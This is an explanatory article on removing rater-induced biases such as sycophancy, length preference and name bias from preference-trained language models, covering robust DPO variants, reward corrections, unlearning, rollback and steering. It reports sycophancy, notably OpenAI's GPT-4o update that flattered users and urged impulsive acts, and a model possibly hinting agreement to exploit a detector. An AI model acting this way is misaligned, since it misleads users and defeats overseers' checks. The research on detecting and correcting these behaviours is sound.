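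Bukharin and colleagues combined R³M with DPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two human-rated datasets. As judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers beat those of the starting model 64% of the time on Anthropic's dialogues and 62% on summaries of Reddit posts. With ordinary DPO, the figures were 60% and 58%. Each test used 800 prompts, so the four-point gains over ordinary DPO could partly be luck. R³M used a non-zero error term for only 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs.

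The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, so that their share falls towards zero. Luo and colleagues object that this share does not shrink in real preference data as developers collect more. Their method, RW-DPO, allows a fixed share of wrong labels. It gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. At 1, training uses the label as given, at 0 it reverses the label, and at one half the label has no influence. The trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

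Even so, no method can find every wrong label when there is only one label per pair. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and someone knows that the answers' true scores differ by $d$. Luo and colleagues prove that this person would still misjudge whether the label is flipped with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

Careful reviewers also choose the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time when the scores differ by 1 point and 12% of the time when they differ by 2.

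R³M and RW-DPO both treat a label as suspect when it contradicts a model fitted to all the labels. Rare or scattered errors stand out this way, but a shared bias is part of what the model learns. RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO model, and its guarantee requires that model to favor the correct response. On pairs where most votes reflect the bias, the model may favor the wrong one, and RW-DPO could then reverse the correct labels.

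Robust methods can still reduce the harm from some consistent errors. In one of Bukharin and colleagues' simulations, virtual reviewers gave too much weight to the end of each clip of a running robot. When the reviewers were at their most short-sighted, ordinary training reached 69% of the performance possible with the true reward, and R³M reached 79%. Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could easily be reversed by small changes to the model. It predicted test labels better than the other robust methods they tried, whether they flipped labels at random or by length. But they flipped no more than 40% of the labels, so most labels still showed the reviewers' original preferences. When a whole team shares a bias, there is no such majority of unaffected labels.

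### BA-DPO: estimating a named bias

Ferrara and colleagues developed bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) specifically for shared bias. The developer names an attribute, and training estimates how strongly reviewers favour it. Let $u$ be the difference between the implied scores of the preferred and the rejected answer, as in ordinary DPO. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k\,(a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l))\big)\Big]$$

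where $a$ marks the attribute and $\theta_k$ is reviewer $k$'s lean, as before. Training adjusts the language model and the leans together to fit the votes. Only the language model goes into use, so the part of the votes that the leans explain stays out of the chatbot.

A pair therefore has less influence when the bias helped the winning answer. Suppose the estimated lean is 1 and the language model does not yet favour either answer. Each win for the answer with the attribute pulls the model towards the attribute with strength 0.27, and each win for the other answer pulls it away with strength 0.73. If the answer with the attribute wins 73 of 100 such pairs, the total pull is about 20 in each direction, so the model learns no preference for the attribute. In ordinary DPO, every label would pull with strength 0.5, and the total pull towards the attribute would be much stronger than the pull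 away from it. BA-DPO works exactly like DPO when both answers have the attribute or neither does.

The table compares the two methods in the planted-bias experiment and on MultiPref's real ratings. For these results, BA-DPO used a single lean for the whole team. Estimating a separate lean for each reviewer produced almost the same models, so a developer can use the method without knowing who gave which rating.

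| Model and attribute | Before | DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, woman-coded names | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, black-coded names | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, woman-coded names | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, black-coded names | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, answer length | 289 tokens | 384 tokens | 341 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answer length | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344 tokens |

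BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift towards the planted attributes. An automatic judge that saw the answers without their signatures scored the BA-DPO models' answers about as highly as the DPO models', so the correction did not lower quality. For comparison, Ferrara and colleagues tested Group-DRO, which removed only 4–18% of the shift because it deals with disagreement between groups of reviewers rather than bias that all groups share.

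On MultiPref, BA-DPO removed about half of the added length. Some of the longer answers may have been better, so removing all of the added length is not necessarily the goal. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also compared how accurately the models' implied scores predicted reviewers' choices when the answers differed clearly in length and when the lengths were similar. For the smaller model, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher on pairs that differed in length with DPO, but only 2 points higher with BA-DPO. R-DPO, an older method that penalises length by a fixed amount, removed 77–89% of the added length but apparently overcorrected. Its accuracy was about 4 points lower on pairs that differed in length, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a preference for shorter answers.

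BA-DPO requires the developer to name the attribute, and software must be able to recognise it in an answer. Length and Markdown are easy to recognise, but a political slant is much harder. When Ferrara and colleagues named only one of the two planted attributes, BA-DPO removed only part of that one and left the other in the model. The method also does not correct random errors.

Somebody must also decide how often the chatbot should use the attribute, because the votes don't show how much of a shared preference is bias. By default, BA-DPO aims to keep the reference model's rate, including any bias that model already had, but the developer can set a different target. If the reference model uses an attribute 80% of the time and the target is 50%, the theory requires a shift of only 0.14 points at $\beta=0.1$. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target normative and recommend involving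 the people it affects. Equal use is a natural target for women's and men's names, but it is less clear what share of answers about taxation should favour lower taxes.

### Adjusting the reward model's scores

If there is a separate reward model, the developer can keep it and correct its scores. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for answers that endorse a user's false belief. As before, let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers. The smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common is

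$$\max\left(0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Subtracting the penalty from the score of every agreeing answer produces a model that is no more sycophantic than the reference model, and otherwise as close as possible to the model that uncorrected training would have produced. If agreeing and correcting answers are equally good and reviewers favour agreement with strength $\theta$, the penalty equals $\theta$.

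In the earlier example, where one in ten corrections was excellent, training at $\beta=2$ raised agreement from 50% to 55%. A penalty of 0.40 points would keep it at 50%. At $\beta=0.5$ the formula gives no penalty, because training already reduces agreement.

Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Either version needs software that detects the false belief and recognises when an answer endorses it. The language model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by hinting at agreement without stating it. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement made the answers picked by best-of-$N$ selection less sycophantic. Even if it works as intended, the penalty only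 prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy in the reference model remains.

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model from the inside. For length, they fed it short and long correct answers to the same questions and recorded its internal activations, the list of numbers $h$ from which its last layer calculates the score. The difference between the two groups' average activations gives a direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) that represents length. They then remove that direction from every answer's activations before the model calculates the score:

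$$h' = h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Correcting for length reduced the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.611 to 0.067 in the older DeBERTa reward model on a general benchmark. Fein and colleagues also had five reward models choose among 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. The average strength of the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of chosen answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction for length reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while a similar correction for the models' tendency to give hedged answers lower scores left it at 70.1%.

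The technique did not work for sycophancy. Lowering the reward models' scores for responses that agreed with users who were wrong also lowered their scores for responses that agreed with users who were right, apparently because the models represent both kinds of agreement along the same internal direction. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model on the corrected scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a chatbot.

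*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more convenient reward model, which does not require naming the attribute to correct for. It builds each score from many separate factors and pushes most of them towards zero, so superficial ones tend to drop out. On a test where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. The method also did better than ordinary training when 10–40% of the labels were wrong.

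Duan and colleagues then trained a language model with the new rewards. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of comparisons and the starting model's in 22%. These comparisons measured overall quality and did not test whether the bias towards length had gone. If nearly all reviewers favour long answers, length predicts their labels as well as a real strength does, and the method's preference for fewer factors cannot be relied on to remove it.

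### Replacing the reviewers

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI developed rule-based rewards, which replace human safety ratings with many small judgements by a language model. The developer breaks a rule down into statements, such as "the refusal contains a short apology" or "the answer judges the user", and the language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of an answer. The developer then adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. Because the rules define what counts, this can remove reviewers' random mistakes as well as any shared bias that the rules address. In Mu and colleagues' comparison, the method did better than human safety ratings. It suits rules that break down into facts about an answer, which is harder to do for political balance.

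Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses broader written principles. A language model first criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of new answers using the same principles, and the developer trains a reward model on its choices instead of reviewers' labels. In the original version, people still rated helpfulness, and the AI labels covered only harmlessness.

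An AI judge avoids errors from fatigue, but if one judge supplies every label, any bias it has affects them all. Ferrara and colleagues saw this with the reward model they used to judge quality. On MultiPref, it ranked the versions of Llama almost exactly by answer length, from 4.9 points for the reference model to 6.7 for the version with the longest answers. The reference model probably deserved a lower score because it had no preference training, but the scores of the versions trained by different methods also largely followed length. Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to the style of particular language models, which suggests that a judge may also favour answers that sound familiar.

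AI judges also often disagree with people. Gao and colleagues list disagreement rates of 22% for summaries of Reddit posts and 28–30% for Anthropic's dialogues. They count every disagreement as an error by the AI, although the person may sometimes have been wrong.

An AI judge's biases are easier to measure than those of human reviewers. A developer can add a warning about climate change to a thousand answers, have the judge compare them with the originals, and correct its instructions the same day. The same test with human reviewers would take much longer, and they might notice the pattern.

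Developers can also train a model on the written rules directly. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI says such techniques help but are "not a complete solution". A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the rules, which OpenAI says it treats as a serious bug. None of these methods corrects a slant in the rules. A judge that applies a bad rule consistently, as the AI judges did with the CPR instructions, passes it on to the model more reliably than a team of reviewers would.

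### What has to be done again

How much work the developer has to repeat depends on where it made the correction.

| Correction | Ratings | Reward model | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidelines or second ratings | Collect again | Retrain | Repeat |
| Filtering | Keep a subset | Retrain | Repeat |
| Noise-corrected loss or R³M | Keep | Retrain | Repeat |
| BA-DPO | Keep | Not needed | Repeat |
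| Penalty or correction of activations | Keep | Keep and adjust | Repeat |
| Rules or AI feedback | Replace with AI judgements | Retrain or supplement | Repeat |

Developers who use the DPO version of a method can skip the reward model, but every developer has to repeat the fine-tuning, and the result depends on which model the new run starts from. Suppose the original reference model used an attribute in 50% of its answers, and training on biased ratings at $\beta=0.5$ raised this to 88%. If the developer now uses the biased model as the reference model, the ideal result is still 88%, because the corrected reward neither rewards nor penalizes the attribute. Starting again from the original reference model gives 50%. The developer could also start from the biased model but set the KL penalty to measure the distance from the original one. The ideal result is then also 50%, though a short run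 may not reach it.

Retraining has to start from a checkpoint saved before the developer first used the biased ratings. That checkpoint may be several versions old if the developer has repeated preference training. If the developer made the reward model by copying a biased chat model, the reward model also has to be rebuilt from a model that wasn't trained on those ratings.

Data that the biased model produced can bring the bias back. Example answers it wrote would teach the attribute to the new reference model before preference training begins. Preference pairs it wrote are a problem even if reviewers label them correctly, because so few of them differ in the attribute. The developer should also replace any labels or scores that the biased model gave as a judge, because a judge may pass a preference on to a closely related model, as in Kim and Choi's experiment. The developer needs a record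 of which model wrote or rated each item in order to find this material.

Repeating preference training usually takes much less computation than repeating pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final training stage of the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. The share is probably higher for newer models, which go through much more reinforcement learning.

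The choice of method adds little to the computation needed for retraining, although filtering can add more. R³M and RW-DPO need only one extra short calculation per pair each time they update the error terms or weights, and Ferrara and colleagues did each BA-DPO run on a single Nvidia A100 processor. In the version of filtering that Bukharin and colleagues tested, the developer trains one model to find doubtful pairs and a second on the rest, which doubles the computation. This version did slightly better than R³M on summaries (62.6% against 62.1%) but much worse on dialogues (55.1% against 64.1%).

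New human ratings can cost more than computation, especially if experts have to supply them. The developer also has to fully retest the model's safety and usefulness, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the bias.

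## Removing a bias from a model that is already trained

Developers cannot always repeat the training. They may no longer have the ratings, or a biased chatbot may already be in use by millions of people and need a fix within hours. They then have to alter the finished model or go back to an older one.

### Why a rating cannot simply be deleted

A trained language model has no record of individual ratings. In the fossil-fuel example, a label that prefers the refusal can also raise the reward model's scores for refusals on topics that no reviewer rated, and the language model learns from those scores. Making the original refusal less likely would not undo what the language model learned on the other topics.

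Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never used certain data. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the usual objective as a balance between two losses:

$$\min_\theta\ -\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the model's error on the data it should forget, $\mathcal{L}_r$ is its error on the data it should retain, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the model often starts to produce uniform, low-quality text.

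Researchers developed many unlearning methods for private or copyrighted text, which a model can learn not to reproduce. Preference pairs are harder to unlearn. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* that a pair compares two answers, whereas the language model produces only one, so nothing in its output corresponds directly to the pair. DPO is a partial exception because it trains the language model on the pairs themselves, so a developer could reverse the training step that used a given pair. But the pair also influenced every later step, and reversing one step does not recompute the others.

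### Returning to an earlier version

The simplest remedy is to restore a version from before the bias appeared. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

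The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed.

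These ratings came from users, who, unlike paid reviewers, had no guidelines to break. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer is using the button as intended. OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The case is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can pick up a preference that many raters share, but not evidence about careless reviewers.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The new version did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reaction, in effect relying on users' opinions to check for a bias in users' ratings.

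OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the later account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before each launch, and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even if trials with users went well.

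A rollback is quick, but it discards everything else in the update. The GPT-4o update, for example, also included work on memory and fresher data. A rollback also requires an earlier version without the bias. OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as more balanced, but did not say it was free of sycophancy. If a bias entered in the first round of preference training, the only earlier versions without it have had no preference training.

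### Unlearning through the reward model

Liu and colleagues' method follows the path of the ratings. It first corrects the reward model and then uses it to correct the language model, in four steps:

1. Have the tuned model answer 500 prompts that were kept out of training, and score the answers with a public reward model. Answers below a threshold, which the researchers set by judging 50 answers themselves, count as bad. In their experiments, 24–29% did.
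2. Trace each bad answer to a set of training pairs.
3. Reverse the effect of those pairs on the original reward model.
4. Tune the language model on the corrected reward, while keeping its answers to the other prompts close to what they were.

The second step uses the list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ from which the reward model's last layer calculates an answer's score. For each training pair, the method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's list. It then collects the pairs whose differences are closest to the bad answer's list, one at a time, until a weighted average of them reproduces it:

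$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y)=\sum_i \omega_i\,\big(\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\omega_i=1$$

If no weighted average reproduces the list exactly, the method searches for the closest one. Because the last layer is linear, the bad answer's score is then the same weighted average of the score gaps in those pairs. Training made these gaps large, which would explain why the bad answer scored well.

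This test measures only resemblance, whereas influence functions estimate how the score would change if a pair had less weight. It also compares the features of a single answer with differences between answers, although only differences in score have a meaning under the Bradley–Terry model. The traced pairs are therefore plausible but unproven causes.

The method may also trace a bad response to pairs that were rated reasonably, so a developer could not use the traced pairs as a list of ratings that broke the guidelines. In one example, a user wanted to look professional for an interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested leggings or high-rise jeans. The method traced this to a pair in which someone had asked about comfortable, casual trousers and the preferred answer recommended leggings. That rating was reasonable, but the reward model had applied it to the wrong situation.

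In the third step, Liu and colleagues run the reward model's training backwards on the traced pairs $S$. With learning rate $\alpha$ and $L$ as the log-likelihood of the labels, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_t,S)$$

Each update lowers the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The updates don't stop on their own once the label's influence is gone. They get larger, because each pair's weight grows from 0.27 when the preferred answer leads by 1 point to 0.73 when it trails by 1. A developer who continues for too long teaches the reward model the opposite preference.

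The last step starts from the tuned model $\pi_0$ and uses the corrected reward $r_u$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The reward applies only to prompts that had bad answers, and the KL penalty only to prompts that had good ones.

### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. They used GPT-4 to compare the tuned models' answers to new prompts with answers from the model before preference training. The tuned models' answers won 67–71% of the comparisons before unlearning and 73–80% afterwards, with gains of 4 to 13 percentage points.

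The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers after unlearning to those of the PPO model it started from, on the 500 prompts used for the repair. It gives results for unlearning with and without the KL penalty on the good prompts.

| Model and task | Bad prompts, with penalty | All prompts, with penalty | Bad prompts, no penalty | All prompts, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
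| OPT 1.3B, dialogue | 79% | 71% | 84% | 39% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 76% | 72% | 89% | 46% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 76% | 69% | 89% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 80% | 74% | 92% | 41% |

Without the penalty, the repair fixed the bad answers more thoroughly but made the model worse overall. Since about a quarter of the prompts had bad answers, the figures imply that the repaired model won only about 13–29% of comparisons on prompts the original had answered well. A developer who checked only the prompts with bad answers would have chosen this more harmful version.

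With the penalty, the same calculation gives the new model about 67–72% of the wins on the good prompts. This is surprising, since the method was supposed to leave those answers mostly unchanged. Perhaps the extra round of training improved the model in general, regardless of which pairs the model unlearned. Reversing an equal number of randomly chosen pairs would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues report no such comparison.

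They also did not retrain a model without the traced pairs, arguing that retraining would take too much computation. The traced pairs made up 2.1–2.4% of the reward model's training data, and the final tuning used about 3% as much data as the original reinforcement learning. These figures leave out the computation needed for tracing, which in the worst case grows with the number of training pairs to the power of 4.5, so doubling the dataset could multiply it by about 23.

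They also argue that a pair can mislead the model on one prompt and help it on others, as with the casual trousers, so removing the pair altogether could make other answers worse. That is a good reason to prefer their method for improving quality. But the method is therefore designed to keep some of the pairs' influence, so its result should differ from that of a model trained without them.

To use the method against a bias, a developer would need a judge that marks biased answers as bad. Liu and colleagues marked answers by overall quality. A judge with a political slant or a habit of agreeing with users could rate answers with the same bias as high quality.

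Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, found another reason to choose carefully what a model unlearns. They had a Llama 2 model unlearn undesirable texts directly, in 150 random groups of 32. Unlearning some groups improved the model's alignment with human preferences, while unlearning others made it worse. Their approximation for a single text $x$ that is unlearned with weight $\omega$ is

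$$\Delta J\approx-\frac{\omega}{2}\,\nabla J^{\top}\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_F(x)$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\mathcal{L}_F(x)$ is the loss that unlearning reduces. Unlearning a text helps only if the change that makes the text less likely also raises the reward on other answers. Feng and colleagues use this to select and weight the texts. For a developer with a list of suspicious ratings, it suggests that reversing all of them at full strength is unlikely to be the best repair.

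### Fine-tuning on new pairs

A developer can train the biased model on new ratings instead of correcting the old ones. The obvious choice is a balanced set of pairs that differ only in the attribute, with each version preferred half the time. As with retraining, this works only if the reference model is the original, unbiased one. If the developer no longer has that model and uses the biased one as the reference, balanced pairs have no effect.

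The new labels then have to be biased the other way, but only slightly. Suppose the biased model uses an attribute 96.7% of the time, which is a log-odds of 3.38. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal DPO model uses it 50% of the time if responses with the attribute win 42% of the new pairs. If they win only 35%, the model uses the attribute about 6% of the time. The amplification that turned a moderate preference into a strong bias also works in reverse, so a slightly excessive correction can create the opposite bias.

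Ferrara and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the intended correction into the loss. They took the small Qwen model that DPO had taught to sign with woman-coded names 96% of the time and black-coded names 99% of the time. It answered 3,000 new prompts, and they kept the 2,659 answers signed with a name from their list. For each of these, they made pairs of copies that differed only in the gender or the race that the name suggested. Each pair appeared twice, once with each copy as the winner, so no reviewer had to choose. The loss for the two versions together is

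$$-\log\sigma(u+b)-\log\sigma(-u-b)$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two copies' implied scores and $b$ is a fixed offset. The loss is lowest at $u=-b$, so the offset alone determines what the model learns. For a model at 96.7%, reaching 50% takes an offset of 0.34 at $\beta=0.1$.

The calculated offset was too weak. After 1,000 training steps, the probability of a woman-coded name had fallen only to 74% and that of a black-coded name to 75%. Ferrara and colleagues tried three offset strengths on one model, fitted a line to the results and used it to choose a stronger offset. With that offset, the probabilities averaged 50% and 47% over three models. Offsets chosen from the same line also brought a model to within 7 percentage points of targets of 30% and 70%. Answer length and quality, as scored by an automatic judge, barely changed.

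These percentages are the probabilities that the model assigned to the names on the list. The names it wrote were less balanced. In one of the models that had reached parity, 69% of the signatures still had names coded as black and female. When the target was 30%, 92% had names coded as white and male. Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to text generation concentrating on a few names. Users see the generated text, and by that measure the repair was incomplete at one setting and excessive at another.

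Names are an easy case because software can swap a name without changing the rest of the answer. To remove a political slant the same way, a developer would need pairs of answers that differ in slant but not in accuracy or completeness.

### Editing the weights

Instead of training on examples of good behaviour, a developer can try to locate the bias in the network and subtract it. One technique, which Li and colleagues describe, trains a copy of the model to show *more* of the unwanted behaviour. The difference between the copy's weights $\theta_a$ and the original weights $\theta$ is called a task vector, and the developer moves the original model in the opposite direction:

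$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\lambda\,(\theta_a-\theta)$$

Researchers have subtracted task vectors to make models write less toxic text. In Li and colleagues' comparison of unlearning methods, however, task vectors rate low for preserving a model's other abilities. A task vector also includes weight changes unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, so subtracting it removes those changes too. A refined version of the method splits the task vector into components and subtracts only the undesired ones.

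Other methods edit only a small part of the network. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, looked for the neurons that contribute most to what a model should forget, and changed only those neurons and the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. They tested this on facts about invented authors. Before the edit, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model correctly answered 85% of the questions it was meant to forget and 86% of those it was meant to retain. Afterwards, it correctly answered 20% and 78%. With a similar method that lacked the restriction, the model forgot more (10%) but retained less (72%).

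A bias may be harder to isolate than a fact, because a preference for agreeing with users can affect almost any conversation, while the birthplace of an invented author matters for only a few questions. Agarwal and colleagues tested only the removal of memorised information, so a developer cannot infer from their results how well the method would remove a bias learned from ratings.

### Editing activations while the model answers

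A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's activations as it writes. In this method, called activation steering, the developer looks for a direction in the activations that separates two kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to the user and holding firm. The developer then shifts the activations along that direction during every answer.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tried to reduce sycophancy in two small trained models, Gemma-3 (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). Each model answered 817 factual questions, and the user then expressed doubt, for example by asking whether it was sure. Without steering, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. Steering a small set of attention heads, which are parts of the attention layers, reduced these rates to 34.4% for Gemma and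 25.0% for Llama.

Steering improved each model's accuracy after the user's challenge in a different way. Gemma's accuracy rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, but the reported figures imply that more than half of this gain came from correcting wrong answers. Llama's rose from 37.2% to 49.3% because it gave up fewer right answers. Instructing Llama to stay truthful, a much simpler remedy, worked nearly as well, raising its accuracy after the challenge to 48.2%. The instruction also improved Llama's first answers, which steering did not.

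The effect of steering depended heavily on which part of the model was edited. In Gemma, a simple classifier could tell from the main stream of activations whether the model was giving in, with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering that stream had less effect than steering the attention heads. Finding where a model represents a bias is therefore not enough to remove it. In Llama, steering the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, often produced repetitive or incoherent text, and steering four of them at once cut the accuracy of the first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

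Steering can also suppress agreement that the developer wants to keep. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 on both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering towards disagreement reduced agreement on these topics by 89%. But it also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, so the model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism.

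Buchan found that the model's activations differed depending on whether it agreed with a fact or merely went along with the user. The steering direction affected both kinds of agreement, because it came from the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing. Fein and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models, where a correction for sycophancy also penalised agreement with users who were right.

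Results from other models vary, so a developer cannot assume that an edit that worked on one model will work on another. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that neither model it examined had a direction suitable for steering. It also cites work in which directions for traits such as doubt reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as a purpose-built direction did, without making the model less accurate when the user was right.

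### Whether the bias is gone or only suppressed

A model that no longer shows a bias may still have it. This is clearest for system prompts and activation steering, which don't change the model's weights, so the original behaviour returns when the prompt or steering is removed.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but doesn't necessarily erase its earlier behavior. In the formula for the ideal fine-tuned model, preference training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by a factor that can be very small but is never zero. Answers that training made rare are therefore still possible, and further training can make them common again.

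*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* cites a study arguing that sycophantic models still represent the correct answer internally but override it. Buchan's finding that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently also suggests that it still distinguished fact from opinion. If training a model to be agreeable leaves its earlier knowledge in place, training it against agreeableness may well leave the agreeable tendency in place too.

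Li and colleagues note a continuing debate over whether unlearning is robust or whether someone could still recover what a model has unlearned. They rate preference optimisation as a moderately robust way to unlearn, and prompts and filters as weak. They rate gradient ascent on the unwanted data as robust but simple, though it tends to damage the rest of the model.

Later training can unintentionally revive a suppressed tendency. For example, fine-tuning a chatbot for a new task can weaken the refusals it learned in safety training, even if the new data are harmless. Even a partial return of a bias would matter. Suppose a repair lowered a model's use of an attribute from 96.7% to 50%. If later training undid a third of that change in log-odds, the rate would rise to 76%.

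In the related case of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that one reward had been limiting sycophancy until other rewards weakened its influence. OpenAI says it builds its models by starting from a pre-trained model and repeating the later stages of training, so the sycophancy probably came back because of the new mix of rewards, not because the tendency had remained hidden in the network. Either way, a developer who has removed a bias needs to test for it again after each update.

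### How to test a removal

The best way to check a repair is to compare the repaired model with one retrained from the same starting point without the suspect ratings. If the repair has removed the effect of those ratings, the two models should use the attribute about equally often and assign similar probabilities to the same answers. If retraining a large model would cost too much, the developer could first compare repair and retraining on a small one.

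A repaired model can match the retrained model and still be biased. Suppose the biased model uses an attribute 90% of the time and the retrained one 70%, because part of the bias came from pre-training. A repair that lowers the rate to 70% removes the effect of the ratings, but the model still favours the attribute. Lowering it to 50% also corrects for the bias from pre-training. The developer has to decide in advance which result it wants, and needs enough prompts and training runs to tell the two apart. With 300 prompts, a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and training the same model again can shift the rate by several more.

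The test prompts should be new, and some should be of a different kind from those used for the repair, for example job recommendations if the repair concerned names in signatures. Prompts should also come in opposing versions, as in Buchan's test. Llama 3 agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with the reverse, which suggests a preference for books rather than sycophancy. The developer should measure both what the model writes and the probabilities it assigns, since Ferrara and colleagues got different results from the two.

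The developer can test whether the bias is only suppressed by training both the repaired model and the retrained model further on ordinary data unrelated to the attribute. If the attribute becomes more common only in the repaired model, the repair had hidden part of the bias. In a stricter version, the developer adds a few examples that favour the attribute and measures which model picks it up faster. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Ferrara and colleagues report training their repaired models further, so it is unclear how long those repairs would last.

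The developer also has to check whether removing the bias damaged the model. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning can reveal lost abilities, but the results without the KL penalty show that the developer also needs to check separately the prompts that the model already answered well. Tests for sycophancy should include cases where the user is right. When Genadi and colleagues challenged the unedited Gemma model, 11% of its answers changed from wrong to right. A model that never changed its answers when challenged would lose those corrections.

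A correction can also shift the bias to another attribute. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model with R-DPO, the older method that penalises length, at the strength its inventors published. The average answer shrank to 138 tokens, less than half its original length, while the share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, higher than after ordinary DPO. The reviewers had favoured both long and formatted answers, and once R-DPO removed the advantage of length, the model relied more on formatting. The developer should therefore measure every attribute the reviewers are known to favour, including those the correction did not target.
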